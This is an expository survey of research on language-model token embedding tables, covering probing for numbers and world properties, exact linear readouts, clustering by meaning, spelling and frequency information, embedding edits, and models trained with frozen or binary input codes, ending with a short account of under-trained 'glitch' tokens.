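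A table of token embeddings allows a cleaner test because each token has only one vector, so researchers can withhold some tokens altogether and test the probe on those. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, using models that have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. They repeatedly trained a probe on 95% of the numbers and tested whether it could identify the rest from among all thousand. A standard classifier cannot do this, since it never learns an output for a number missing from its training data. They therefore assigned every number a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values and trained the probe to match embeddings to these patterns.

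The probe's accuracy was nearly perfect in most of the models, which came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. It was zero on random vectors and when Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the table so that each number had another number's embedding. The shuffled table has the same rows and identifies every token just as well, so the probe's success on the real table must come from an orderly relation between the embeddings and the numbers' values, which training produced.

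A probe's failure is harder to interpret. Earlier, simpler probes recovered numbers so poorly that the embeddings seemed imprecise. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) therefore treats a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on how accurately a model represents numbers. The sine-based probe did badly on the largest OLMo 2 model, yet that model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Its number embeddings may follow a different pattern that no existing probe is built to detect.

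### Decoding a map from word associations

Testing a probe on words withheld from its training rules out memorisation, but a successful probe may still have found something other than the property it was meant to detect. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's internal vectors, and took this as evidence that Llama-2 has a model of the world. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. These averages predicted the coordinates of about 7,000 unseen places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and the year of death of a similar number of unseen people with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

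Llama-2 did considerably better, with values up to 0.91. But in Barenholtz's reanalysis, most of a transformer's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, probes on both kinds of vector ordered the places or people poorly. This suggests that the probes rely on associations, since texts about places in one country share words for its language and institutions, and texts about one century share its vocabulary.

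*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why such associations can yield a map. How often two place names occur together depends mostly on the distance between the places. The paper proves that in word embeddings trained on such statistics, the places lie on a curved sheet, from which a linear probe can easily decode their coordinates.

Barenholtz concludes that decoding a property from a vector isn't enough to show that the vector represents it, because the information could come from fixed word associations. The vectors could still represent location, since a representation could consist of associations. On most philosophical accounts, whether they do depends on further facts, such as what the system uses the information for.

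### When a readout is exact

A probe usually gives a score, which a researcher then converts into a yes or no. *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, preprint, September 2026) sets a stricter standard. In the paper, each vector stands for one entity, and each predicate is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every entity of which the predicate is true. An exact linear readout of a predicate is a fixed list of weights whose dot product with each entity's vector equals that entity's one or zero.

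Let H be the matrix whose columns are the entity vectors, and T the matrix whose rows are the predicates. Add a row of ones to T and call the result [T; 1]. Quigley proves that

every predicate in T has an exact linear readout if and only if every row of [T; 1] is a weighted sum of the rows of H.

The row space of H contains the row space of [T; 1]. This is because a linear readout applies the same list of weights to every column of H, so it can produce only weighted sums of H's rows. The row of ones is needed because Quigley's readouts return two numbers, one for "true" and one for "false", which add up to one.

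The vectors therefore need at least as many dimensions as [T; 1] has linearly independent rows (its rank), and that many is always enough. An affine readout, which can add a constant to the weighted sum, needs one dimension fewer.

Quigley's example has four entities and two predicates, *write* = (1, 1, 0, 0) and *published* = (1, 0, 1, 0). These two rows and the row of ones are linearly independent, so three dimensions are enough. If H consists of these three rows, its columns are the entity vectors.

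| Entity | Vector | Writes | Published | Is entity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights (1, 0, 0) read out *write*, and (0, 1, 0) read out *published*. But the vectors are not independent, because

vector 1 − vector 2 − vector 3 + vector 4 = (0, 0, 0)

The four values of any linear readout must also give zero when combined as in this equation. The values for *write* do, since 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, and so do those for *published*, since 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The values for "is entity 1" give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so no weights can read it out. Choosing other three-dimensional vectors would not help, because the equation holds for any that give exact linear readouts of *write* and *published*. Reading out "is entity 1" as well takes four dimensions, as many as there are entities.

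Exact linear readouts of the identity of every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would require 50,000 dimensions (or 49,999 with a constant), far more than language models have. Each token's row in the embedding matrix still identifies it, but finding the matching row is not a linear readout.

Separability is a weaker condition than exact readability. A predicate is linearly separable if some weighted sum is above a cutoff for every entity the predicate is true of and below it for all the others. The weights (1, 1, 0) give the four entities the values 2, 1, 1 and 0, so a cutoff at 1.5 separates entity 1 from the rest. In Table A, "animal" was also separable, with a cutoff at 2.5, but it was not exactly readable, because a straight-line formula that gives 1 at both 1 and 2 has a slope of zero and so also gives 1 at 3 and 4.

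Neither condition ensures that a readout will predict anything about words it wasn't fitted on. One-hot vectors allow an exact readout of every predicate, because the weights can list the right answer for each word. But weights fitted on some of the words don't help predict the answers for the others.

These bounds are compatible with superposition, in which a model packs many features into few dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly recoverable features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if few features are present at once. If k features can be present together, linear readouts need a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k², while unrestricted readouts need only a multiple of k. Quigley's theorem implies that the linear readouts in such a packed space cannot all be exact, but they can be close enough for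 a cutoff to recover the features.

### No exact predicates in GloVe or word2vec

Quigley tested 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors on two sets of predicates. One set comes from the McRae norms, which record the features people list for everyday concepts, and the other from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into categories. In the table, the defect is the error of the best affine readout fitted to all the words. An exact readout scores 0, and one that gives every word the same value scores 1. The held-out error has a similar scale but is measured on words left out of the fit. The random vectors also have 300 dimensions.

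| | McRae, GloVe | McRae, word2vec | WordNet, GloVe | WordNet, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 532 | 531 | 6,271 | 5,257 |
| Predicates | 76 | 76 | 171 | 143 |
| Dimensions needed for exact affine readouts | 76 | 76 | 165 | 138 |
| Predicates with an exact affine readout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median defect | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Median defect, random vectors | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
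| Separable predicates | 76 | 76 | 159 | 136 |
| Separable predicates, random vectors | 76 | 76 | 87 | 80 |
| Median held-out error | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Median held-out error, random vectors | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

No predicate had an exact readout in either set of vectors, and the smallest defect was 0.25. Most predicates were still separable. On the McRae norms this means little, because random vectors separated every predicate too. With 300 dimensions and only about 530 words, a flat boundary can fit almost any labels. The WordNet result is more informative, because random vectors separated only categories with at most 63 members. Among the larger categories, GloVe separated 62 of 74 and word2vec 53 of 60. *City* was separable in both sets of vectors, while *action* and *activity* were among the failures.

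Prediction for unseen words was better than chance but poor for most predicates, even though a probe ranked a word that has the property above one that lacks it about 95% of the time. Categories were easier to predict than attributes. *Musical instrument* was the easiest, and colour and size were the hardest. When Quigley allowed the readout to be nonlinear but kept the words in the same order, the error for *musical instrument* fell to 0.16 with GloVe and 0.05 with word2vec, though only eighteen concepts in the norms are instruments.

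The vectors had enough dimensions for exact readouts, so their size does not explain the failure. Quigley confirmed this by training new vectors directly on the truth values. These gave exact readouts, up to rounding error, at every tested size that met the theoretical minimum. At 300 dimensions, vectors with exact linear readouts could also keep most of the variation in the original GloVe and word2vec vectors, about 98 to 99% on the McRae norms and 80 to 83% on WordNet. But Quigley's training used the correct answers for every word, so it doesn't show that a model could learn such vectors from text alone.

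### Exactness and determinacy

The absence of exact readouts is weak evidence against determinate content. On the larger WordNet set, a readout has 301 adjustable numbers, including the constant, and must produce exactly the right value for 6,271 words. Almost any embedding table that wasn't built for this purpose will fail. The labels also contain errors that a good embedding should not reproduce. For example, Quigley counts a McRae feature as false of a concept if fewer than five participants mentioned it, although people leave out many things that are true.

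A language model also doesn't have to read its embeddings linearly. The nonlinear steps in its layers can act as cutoffs or multiply two readings together. In the four-entity example, multiplying the readings for *write* and *published* gives 1 for entity 1 and 0 for the others, which no linear readout can do. Similarly, a fuel gauge can represent the volume in the tank even if its needle doesn't move in proportion to that volume.

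Exact readouts would not establish determinate content either. One-hot vectors allow an exact readout of every predicate, including arbitrary ones such as "is a cat or a Tuesday", but hardly anyone thinks a one-hot vector means anything by itself. Quigley's framework also assumes what each vector stands for. He notes that a vocabulary differs from a domain of entities, and treats each word as the name of one entity. The vector for *bat* therefore has to stand for a single thing with the features of both the animal and the baseball bat.

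This assumption matters even for a word with only one sense. Suppose a readout of a language model's embedding table returned 1 for *cat*, *dog* and every other animal word, and 0 for everything else. These outputs would be correct both for "is an animal", applied to the things the words name, and for "is a word for an animal", applied to the words themselves. The same weights read out both, so the readout cannot show whether the vector for *cat* represents cats or the word *cat*.

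## What is found when trained embedding tables are examined

A probe tests for a property that a researcher has picked in advance. Researchers can also group the vectors by distance alone and then look at which tokens are in each group. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa-base, an open-source transformer from 2019 trained to fill in missing words. Its embedding table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers.

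### Two hundred clusters

Grindrod and Grindrod used k-means clustering. The method places a chosen number of centre points, here 200, and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. K-means uses no labels and depends only on distances, so rotating the table would not affect the result.

K-means would divide even a random table into 200 groups, so the evidence lies in what the members of a group have in common. Grindrod and Grindrod set 74 clusters aside, mostly because they were tiny or contained only word fragments and special symbols. Many others followed typography or grammar, with only capitalised words, only adjectives or only words in *-ing*. After reading through the lists, they judged 67 clusters to be clear cases of grouping by meaning. Six of them show the range:

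| Label | Tokens nearest the centre |
|---|---|
| Familial relations | mother, father, dad, parents, mom |
| Smell | smell, smelled, smells, scent, aroma |
| Division | split, divided, separated, separating, divide |
| Negative terms | horrible, bizarre, ridiculous, disgusting, terrible |
| Political names | Trump, Obama, Putin, Tillerson, Clinton |
| Commerce | transformation, implementation, reduction, evaluation, inception |

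Spelling and grammar can't explain most of these groups, since *scent* and *aroma* look nothing like *smell*. The political names belong together because of facts about the world, and Grindrod and Grindrod accept that such models don't clearly separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of meaning. The label "Commerce" is doubtful, because the group's five central words have no special link to trade but all end in *-tion*. People who look for a theme in a list of words tend to find one, and the figure of 67 depends on Grindrod and Grindrod's own reading.

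Typography also separates words with related meanings. Colours and flavours appear together in two clusters, one with *Blue* and *Chocolate* near its centre and the other with *purple* and *chocolate*.

### Testing the clusters against human ratings

The second part of the study doesn't depend on the labels. Psychologists have collected ratings of thousands of English words, and Grindrod and Grindrod used five sets of them:

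- valence, or how pleasant a word is;
- concreteness;
- iconicity, or how far a word's form resembles its meaning, as in *fizzle*;
- taboo;
- age of acquisition, the age at which people learn the word.

For each cluster, they tested whether its ratings could be a random sample of the ratings for the whole vocabulary. Cluster 172, the negative terms, has 340 words with a valence rating. The table groups them by the whole-number part of the rating, with 1 the least pleasant.

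| Valence | All rated tokens | Expected in a random 340 | Found in cluster 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 576 | 22 | 117 |
| 3 | 984 | 38 | 149 |
| 4 | 1,740 | 68 | 52 |
| 5 | 3,021 | 117 | 12 |
| 6 | 1,760 | 68 | 6 |
| 7 | 587 | 23 | 0 |
| 8 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

The multinomial formula gives the probability of drawing exactly these counts by chance:

P = m! / (C₁! × C₂! × … × C₈!) × p₁^C₁ × p₂^C₂ × … × p₈^C₈

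Here m is 340, each C is a count from the last column, and each p is the corresponding band's share of all rated tokens. The product of the powers of p is the probability of drawing the words in one particular order, and the fraction is the number of possible orders. For cluster 172, the natural logarithm of P is −354.667.

Any exact set of counts is improbable, so even a typical random sample of 340 words scores around −20. Grindrod and Grindrod therefore drew 100,000 random samples of the same size for each cluster. They called a cluster sensitive to a rating only if a random sample had a probability under 0.00005 of scoring as low. At that cutoff, testing 200 clusters on five ratings would produce about 0.05 false positives on average, too few to explain the results.

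| Rating | Tokens with a rating | Sensitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Age of acquisition | 10,574 | 36 |
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Iconicity | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |

Of the 200 clusters, 73 were sensitive to at least one of the five ratings, and none was sensitive to all five. Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the taboo clusters because each had only one rated word, and one of the age clusters because it had only five. They also doubt the iconicity result, because none of the nine clusters sensitive to iconicity clearly captures it, and the ratings may reflect the number of syllables in a word.

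A cluster can be sensitive to a rating because of some other property that goes with it. For instance, the clusters sensitive to taboo included the medical terms. Grindrod and Grindrod reply that clusters organised only by grammar or word form could not plausibly line up with such ratings. That seems too hasty for concreteness, because nouns in *-tion* are mostly abstract, so a cluster that grouped them by their ending would line up with concreteness ratings. Age of acquisition has a similar problem, as Grindrod and Grindrod acknowledge, because people tend to learn frequent words early.

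Clustering by valence is better evidence. *Horrible* and *incredible* are both adjectives that end in *-ible* and fit many of the same sentences, but *horrible* is in the cluster of negative terms and *incredible* is in a cluster of positive ones.

The mutual information between cluster and valence was nevertheless low. This figure averages over all rated words, and most clusters, such as those of tools or time zones, contain roughly the ordinary mix of pleasant and unpleasant words. Valence therefore organises only some regions of the table, and a word's cluster is usually a poor guide to how pleasant the word is. The clusters are also a crude summary of the vectors. Naming one of 200 clusters takes at most 7.6 bits, so a low figure for clusters doesn't show that the 768 numbers in each vector contain little information about valence.

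### Meaning eliminativism

Grindrod and Grindrod aimed their study at "meaning eliminativism", the philosopher François Recanati's name for the view that speakers need no store of word meanings because they can work out what an utterance means without one. The view is a response to the fact that what a word contributes to a sentence varies with the occasion. Cutting grass, for example, is a different activity from cutting a cake. Less radical views are that words have rich meanings which context adjusts, or that they have a minimal core which context fills in.

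A language model's token embeddings could be placeholders, or hold only grammatical information, while the layers above them supply the meaning from context. Those layers have more room to store meaning. In RoBERTa-base, they have tens of millions of parameters, while the embedding table has 768 for each token.

The clusters refute the claim that RoBERTa's embeddings are mere placeholders. Placeholders would only have to differ from one another, so nothing would put *horrible* near *terrible*. Grindrod and Grindrod also conclude that language models still require a lexical store, but this doesn't follow, because the arrangement of the table shows what training has put there and not how much the later layers depend on it.

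RoBERTa is also an awkward model for this purpose because it uses one table for both input and output, and the table's use for output shapes it more than its use for input does. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate tables. After the best linear alignment, the shared table had an average cosine of 0.72 with the separate output table and 0.53 with the separate input table. *Horrible* and *terrible* may therefore be close together in RoBERTa because they are good guesses for the same gaps, rather than because they have similar effects as inputs.

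Larger models with separate input and output tables remove some of this doubt. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, examined 339 training snapshots of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. They compared the distances between embeddings with people's ratings of how similar the same words are. The input tables came to correlate with the ratings within about 10,000 training steps, and the output tables behaved similarly. The embeddings matched similarity much better than relatedness (*cup* and *mug* are similar, while *cup* and *coffee* are only related). Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), quoted by Zimmerman and colleagues, found that similarities between input embeddings are highly interpretable, though the geometry differs between model families.

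So grouping by meaning is not peculiar to RoBERTa or to shared tables, even if nobody should expect the same 67 clusters elsewhere.

### Letters the model never receives

Embedding tables also hold information that has little to do with meaning, such as how a token is spelled. A model receives *cat* as a single ID, not as the letters c, a and t. *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) trained probes that could often predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The same probes did no better than chance on random vectors.

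In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) repeated the test with a correction for token length. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can score higher by using information about length. When they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, accuracy on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J fell from 88% to 84%, where guessing would give 50%. They also noticed that the much-cited scores in the earlier work, such as 93.7 for GPT-J, appear to cover only *z*, one of the easiest letters.

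Sato and Sasano then trained small models on altered text to find out how information about spelling gets into the embeddings. In one version they replaced each word with a random string that stayed the same throughout, so *she* always became, say, *wij*. In another they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred. They also compared ordinary subword tokens with whole words.

| Training text | Accuracy, subword tokens | Accuracy, whole words |
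|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| A fixed random string for each word | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When tokens are whole words, their embeddings carry information about spelling only if spelling is connected with meaning or grammar. Ordinary English has many such connections. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12% of English words contain a *y*, but 85% of adverbs do, so a vector that marks a word as an adverb also carries information about its letters.

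Sato and Sasano trained a model on words cut into pieces of three letters, so that *enterprise* became *ent*, *erp*, *ris* and *e*. Probes did no better than chance on pieces that begin a word but reached 80.3% on later pieces, because English spelling limits what can follow *ent*. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest another way a model could learn spelling. GPT-J's tokenizer keeps *dictionary* whole after a space but otherwise splits it into *d* and *ictionary*, and a model that can relate the two versions will predict text better. In a test with simple word2vec-style vectors, splitting 5% of words at random raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then occurred too rarely.

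The embedding table contains only partial information about spelling. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tried to decode the letter at each position in a token from the token's embedding. In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, a nonlinear probe got the first letter right for over 80% of tokens, but its accuracy declined with each later letter. A linear probe couldn't extract the letters at all. In a fourth model, Amber-6.7B, even the first letter was hard to recover. Yet Llama-3-8B correctly spelled out 94.4% of its tokens when given a few examples in its prompt. The letters become almost perfectly decodable in the later layers, so a model's ability to spell is poor evidence about what its embedding table contains.

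Models also benefit when their designers supply spelling directly. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, averaged each token's usual embedding with a vector built from its letters. In their largest model, accuracy at counting the letters in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and general prediction improved about as much as it would have with 8% more computation. This suggests that ordinary embedding tables don't already contain spelling in a form that models can easily use.

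### Word frequency and traces of the random start

How common a token is also affects its row. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count in a large body of text and the variance of the numbers in its embedding. The numbers for rarer tokens tend to be more spread out, which generally makes their vectors longer. LayerNorm then gives all the vectors nearly the same length, but information about the count can still be recovered.

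*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) also describes frequent tokens as having shorter vectors, but the pattern depends on the table and the stage of training. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* measured vector lengths in OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the separate input table, the lengths had barely changed from their starting values. In the output table and the shared table, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then decreased for the most common tokens.

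Frequency also matters because training adjusts a row of a separate input table only when its token occurs in the text. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the distances among the most frequent words lose all trace of the random numbers with which training began, whereas the distances among rarer words still partly reflect them. Some of what distinguishes a rare word's vector is therefore accidental, since training on the same text from different starting numbers would have produced different distances, and rotating the table wouldn't remove the difference. So even if a rare word's vector has determinate content, some of its detail probably contributes nothing to that content.

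### Irregular neighbourhoods

Researchers who treat distance between embeddings as difference in meaning often assume that the vectors lie near a smooth surface, or manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this by counting how many tokens lie within a given distance of a chosen one. Doubling that distance multiplies the count by four if the points evenly cover a flat sheet, and by eight if they evenly fill a solid block. The rate of growth therefore indicates the local dimension, and near any point of a gently curved manifold that rate should stay the same as the radius grows.

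Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, under which the dimension may fall at larger distances but not rise. A rope, for example, is three-dimensional up close and looks like a line from further away. (They call such a structure a fiber bundle.)

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that violate the manifold hypothesis | Violations of the looser hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
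| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test. These failures are enough to reject the claim that all the embeddings lie on a smooth surface, unless the surface bends very sharply, since a surface that bends enough can pass through any finite set of points. They don't show that irregularity is common, but passing the test doesn't prove that the other tokens' neighbourhoods are smooth.

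Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from tokens with several meanings or grammatical roles. For example, *monitor* can be a noun or a verb, and the fragment *aunder* completes *launder*, which can apply to clothes or money. But Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary and quite different irregularities. If ambiguity were the main cause, largely the same tokens should be irregular in both. In Pythia, nearly all the irregular tokens are fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own. Differences in training probably matter at least as much as ambiguity, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some irregularities may be artefacts of training.

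An irregular neighbourhood makes distance a less reliable guide to meaning near that token. It doesn't settle what the vector for *monitor* represents.

### Whether the model uses what the table holds

Examining a table can show that information is organised and easy to extract, but not that the model's own layers extract it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* comes closer to showing that they do, because it combines the embeddings with the weights that act on them. In one attention head, a term that measures how much attention a token attracts regardless of context correlated at −0.68 with the token's frequency. The head is therefore set up to favour rarer tokens, which suggests that the model uses information related to frequency.

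One of Rabe and colleagues' comparisons suggests that language models may not need word meanings in their embedding tables. They trained a version of their largest model without the usual token embeddings, so that each input vector came from the token's spelling alone. Its prediction error on new text was 2.915, compared with 2.912 for the ordinary model. There is no reason for vectors built from letters to place *scent* near *smell*, so the later layers must have supplied almost everything about meaning that an ordinary table might have contributed. A model that does have meanings in its table may still rely on them. But if a model can do almost as well without them, the clusters in RoBERTa don't show that language models need them.

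## What happens when embeddings are altered, replaced or left untrained

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its embedding table by changing the table and observing the model's behavior. Some have shifted the vectors of a trained model. Others have trained models on vectors that contain no information about meaning, or fitted a vector for a new word while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Ordinary training also leaves the vectors of some rare tokens almost untouched, which creates a natural experiment.

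### Making winter more beautiful

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline checked that directions in the embedding table match human judgements, then shifted vectors. The judgements came from a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, with an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale. The researchers dropped unsuitable scales, as well as words that the models split into several tokens, which left 301 words and 28 scales.

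For each scale they built a direction from ten pairs of antonyms. They subtracted one antonym's embedding from the other's, divided the difference by its length so that every pair counted equally, and averaged the ten results:

**d** = (1/10) × Σ (**a**⁺ − **a**⁻) / ‖**a**⁺ − **a**⁻‖

Here **a**⁺ and **a**⁻ are the embeddings of two antonyms, such as *kind* and *cruel*, and ‖ ‖ stands for length. A word's score on the scale is the cosine of its embedding with **d**. The calculation uses only the model's embedding table.

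In three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, these scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The scales were also related to each other in similar ways. For example, people who call something soft also tend to call it kind, so ratings on those two scales correlate. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between every two scales, first from the ratings and then from the embedding scores of the 12-billion-parameter model. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82, or 0.73 when the embedding scores covered the model's whole vocabulary.

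Three combinations of the 28 scales account for 40 to 55% of the variation in the embedding scores, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. In the survey, the three combinations roughly measure how good, strong and active something is. In Gemma, the first also measures goodness and the third roughly measures activity, but the second separates colourful and savoury things from blank and bland ones.

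These results concern only the table, so Kozlowski and colleagues then changed it. They moved a word's vector **w** along one of the directions by 0.35 times its length, then rescaled it to its original length. If **w** starts at right angles to the direction, this turns it by about 19°, which raises its score on that scale from 0 to 0.33 and leaves it with a cosine of 0.94 to the old vector. Preliminary tests had indicated that a shift of this size left the word's definition intact.

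In one example, they moved the vector for *winter* towards *beautiful* on the beautiful–ugly scale. They then asked the model whether it associated winter more with *kind* or with *cruel* and compared the probabilities of the two answers, averaging over ten antonym pairs and both orders of presentation. The shift made the model more likely to call winter kind, though they had not deliberately moved the vector along the kind–cruel scale.

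The side effect has a geometrical explanation. Let **d** and **f** be the directions for beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel, each scaled to length 1. Adding s × **d** to **w** changes its dot product with **f** to

(**w** + s**d**) · **f** = **w** · **f** + s(**d** · **f**)

so the score on kind–cruel rises in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. If that cosine is 0.3 and **w** starts at right angles to both directions, the shift raises the second score from 0 to about 0.10. This much follows from the arithmetic. The experimental finding is that the model's answers followed the scores. Over all pairs of scales, the size of the side effect increased roughly in a straight line with the cosine. For the best-aligned pairs it averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model, and it was smaller but still clear in the other two. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72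 billion parameters gave similar patterns, though Kozlowski and colleagues describe the relationships there as moderately weaker.

This is good evidence that Gemma's layers respond to these directions in the embedding table, but weaker evidence that the model's concept of winter changed. The same antonyms defined the directions and served as the possible answers, and Gemma 3 uses one table for both input and output. Moving *winter* towards *kind* therefore also moves it towards the vector the model uses to score *kind* as an answer. If an attention head merely copied part of the vector for *winter* to the end of the prompt, *kind* would become more likely, and the size of the effect would again depend on the cosine. Comparing versions of one model with tied and untied embeddings, or asking for a free description of winter, would help distinguish the two explanations.

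### Vectors that never learn anything

A model may not need meaning in its embedding table, as Rabe and colleagues' spelling-only version suggested, even though Gemma's layers respond to meaning there. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested the same idea by training transformers on embeddings made from pictures. A program drew each token's characters side by side and shrank the drawing to fit a square of 32 by 32 pixels. It then converted the pixels into a vector by principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along the directions in which they vary most. These vectors stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained. They group tokens mainly by length, not by meaning.

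The models had up to half a billion parameters and were trained on about 9 billion tokens. Their training error fell along almost the same curve as that of matching models with ordinary, trainable embeddings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, one model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29% and its trainable counterpart 11.37%. Bochkov concludes that meaning is not a property of the embedding table, and suggests that trainable embeddings do worse because they must learn a token's form and meaning at once.

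The MMLU scores can't support this, because both models scored below the 25% that random guessing would give on four-option questions. A score of 11% probably reflects trouble with the answer format rather than poor reasoning. Freezing the embeddings also didn't reliably help. Two other models with frozen embeddings, which used a different tokenizer, scored between 4.4% and 16.0% on the subjects Bochkov lists.

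Pictures of tokens still reveal spelling, and with it some grammar, so Bochkov also trained a model on pictures of random black and white pixels, which only distinguish the tokens from one another. This model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), Bochkov replaced the pictures with the token's ID written in binary. If the IDs of *cat* and *dog* were 5847 and 8392, their codes would be 0001011011010111 and 0010000011001000. The model receives these 16 digits repeated 64 times, to fill the 1,024 numbers that its layers expect. After about 17 billion tokens of training, perplexity on new text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) averaged 2.36 over three runs with binary codes and 2.44 over three runs with a learned table. Runs with the same kind of input differed by more than this gap, so the two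 methods did about equally well.

These were small models, and on several tests neither kind did better than guessing. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) repeated the comparison with about 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. This time the ordinary model scored higher on most of the tests that could distinguish the models.

| Percentage correct | Learned table | Binary codes | Binary codes, extra layer | Binary codes, rescaled | Random guessing |
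|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.7 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 44.5 | near 0 |
| Sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 57.8 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 25 |
| Everyday physical problems (PIQA) | 72.7 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 50 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 25.3 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25 |

Part of the gap comes from the length of the vectors, not their meaning. A binary code with eight ones, repeated to the full width, gives a vector of length 32, while the vectors in a learned table start with a length of about 0.9. Rescaling the codes to the usual starting length was enough to raise the LAMBADA score by almost two points. The number of parameters explains little of the remaining gap, because adding a layer restored about two thirds of the parameters saved by removing the table but barely changed the LAMBADA score. The learned table's lead over the rescaled codes on LAMBADA grew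 from about 1.5 points halfway through training to 3.2 points at the end. Bochkov ran each large model only once, so small differences between the columns may be due to chance differences in the initial weights.

A model can therefore acquire most of its ability from input vectors that carry no information about meaning. Any information it has about *cat*, beyond the token's identity, must then be stored elsewhere, though not necessarily in the middle layers. These models kept a separate output table with a trained vector for each token, which could still store information about individual words. Their early layers could also turn each code into something like an ordinary embedding before the rest of the network used it. The first matrix can only give each of the 16 digits its own effect and add these effects up, but the nonlinear steps that follow can treat each combination of digits differently.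 Bochkov accordingly says that the results for the smaller models do not locate all semantic information in a particular layer. The results also give little support to meaning eliminativism, since a network that stores word meanings in its later layers still uses them.

These results don't show where an ordinary model stores its information about words, because a model whose embedding table can't be trained may learn to store that information elsewhere. When the table is trained, it does come to encode meaning, as the clusters and the antonym directions show, and results from the larger models suggest that this improves performance somewhat.

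### Tokens that training left behind

Some rows of ordinary embedding tables remain close to their random starting values. Watkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, describes how researchers found them by accident while clustering GPT-J's embeddings. The same implausible tokens, including *SolidGoldMagikarp* and *petertodd*, were repeatedly nearest the centres of different clusters. When asked to repeat these strings, GPT-J and several versions of GPT-3 produced something else. Rumbelow and Watkins reported the discovery in February 2023, and such tokens became known as glitch tokens.

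Some token embeddings barely change during training, probably because of how the tokenizer is built. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually build the tokenizer from a smaller body of text than the model is trained on. A string that is frequent in the smaller text gets its own token even if it hardly occurs in the training text, where its vector then gets little training. Land and Bartolo call these tokens "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for those that clearly never occurred in the training text. They developed the first systematic methods for finding such tokens automatically, and warn that the tokens can cause garbled output or help users get around a model's safeguards.

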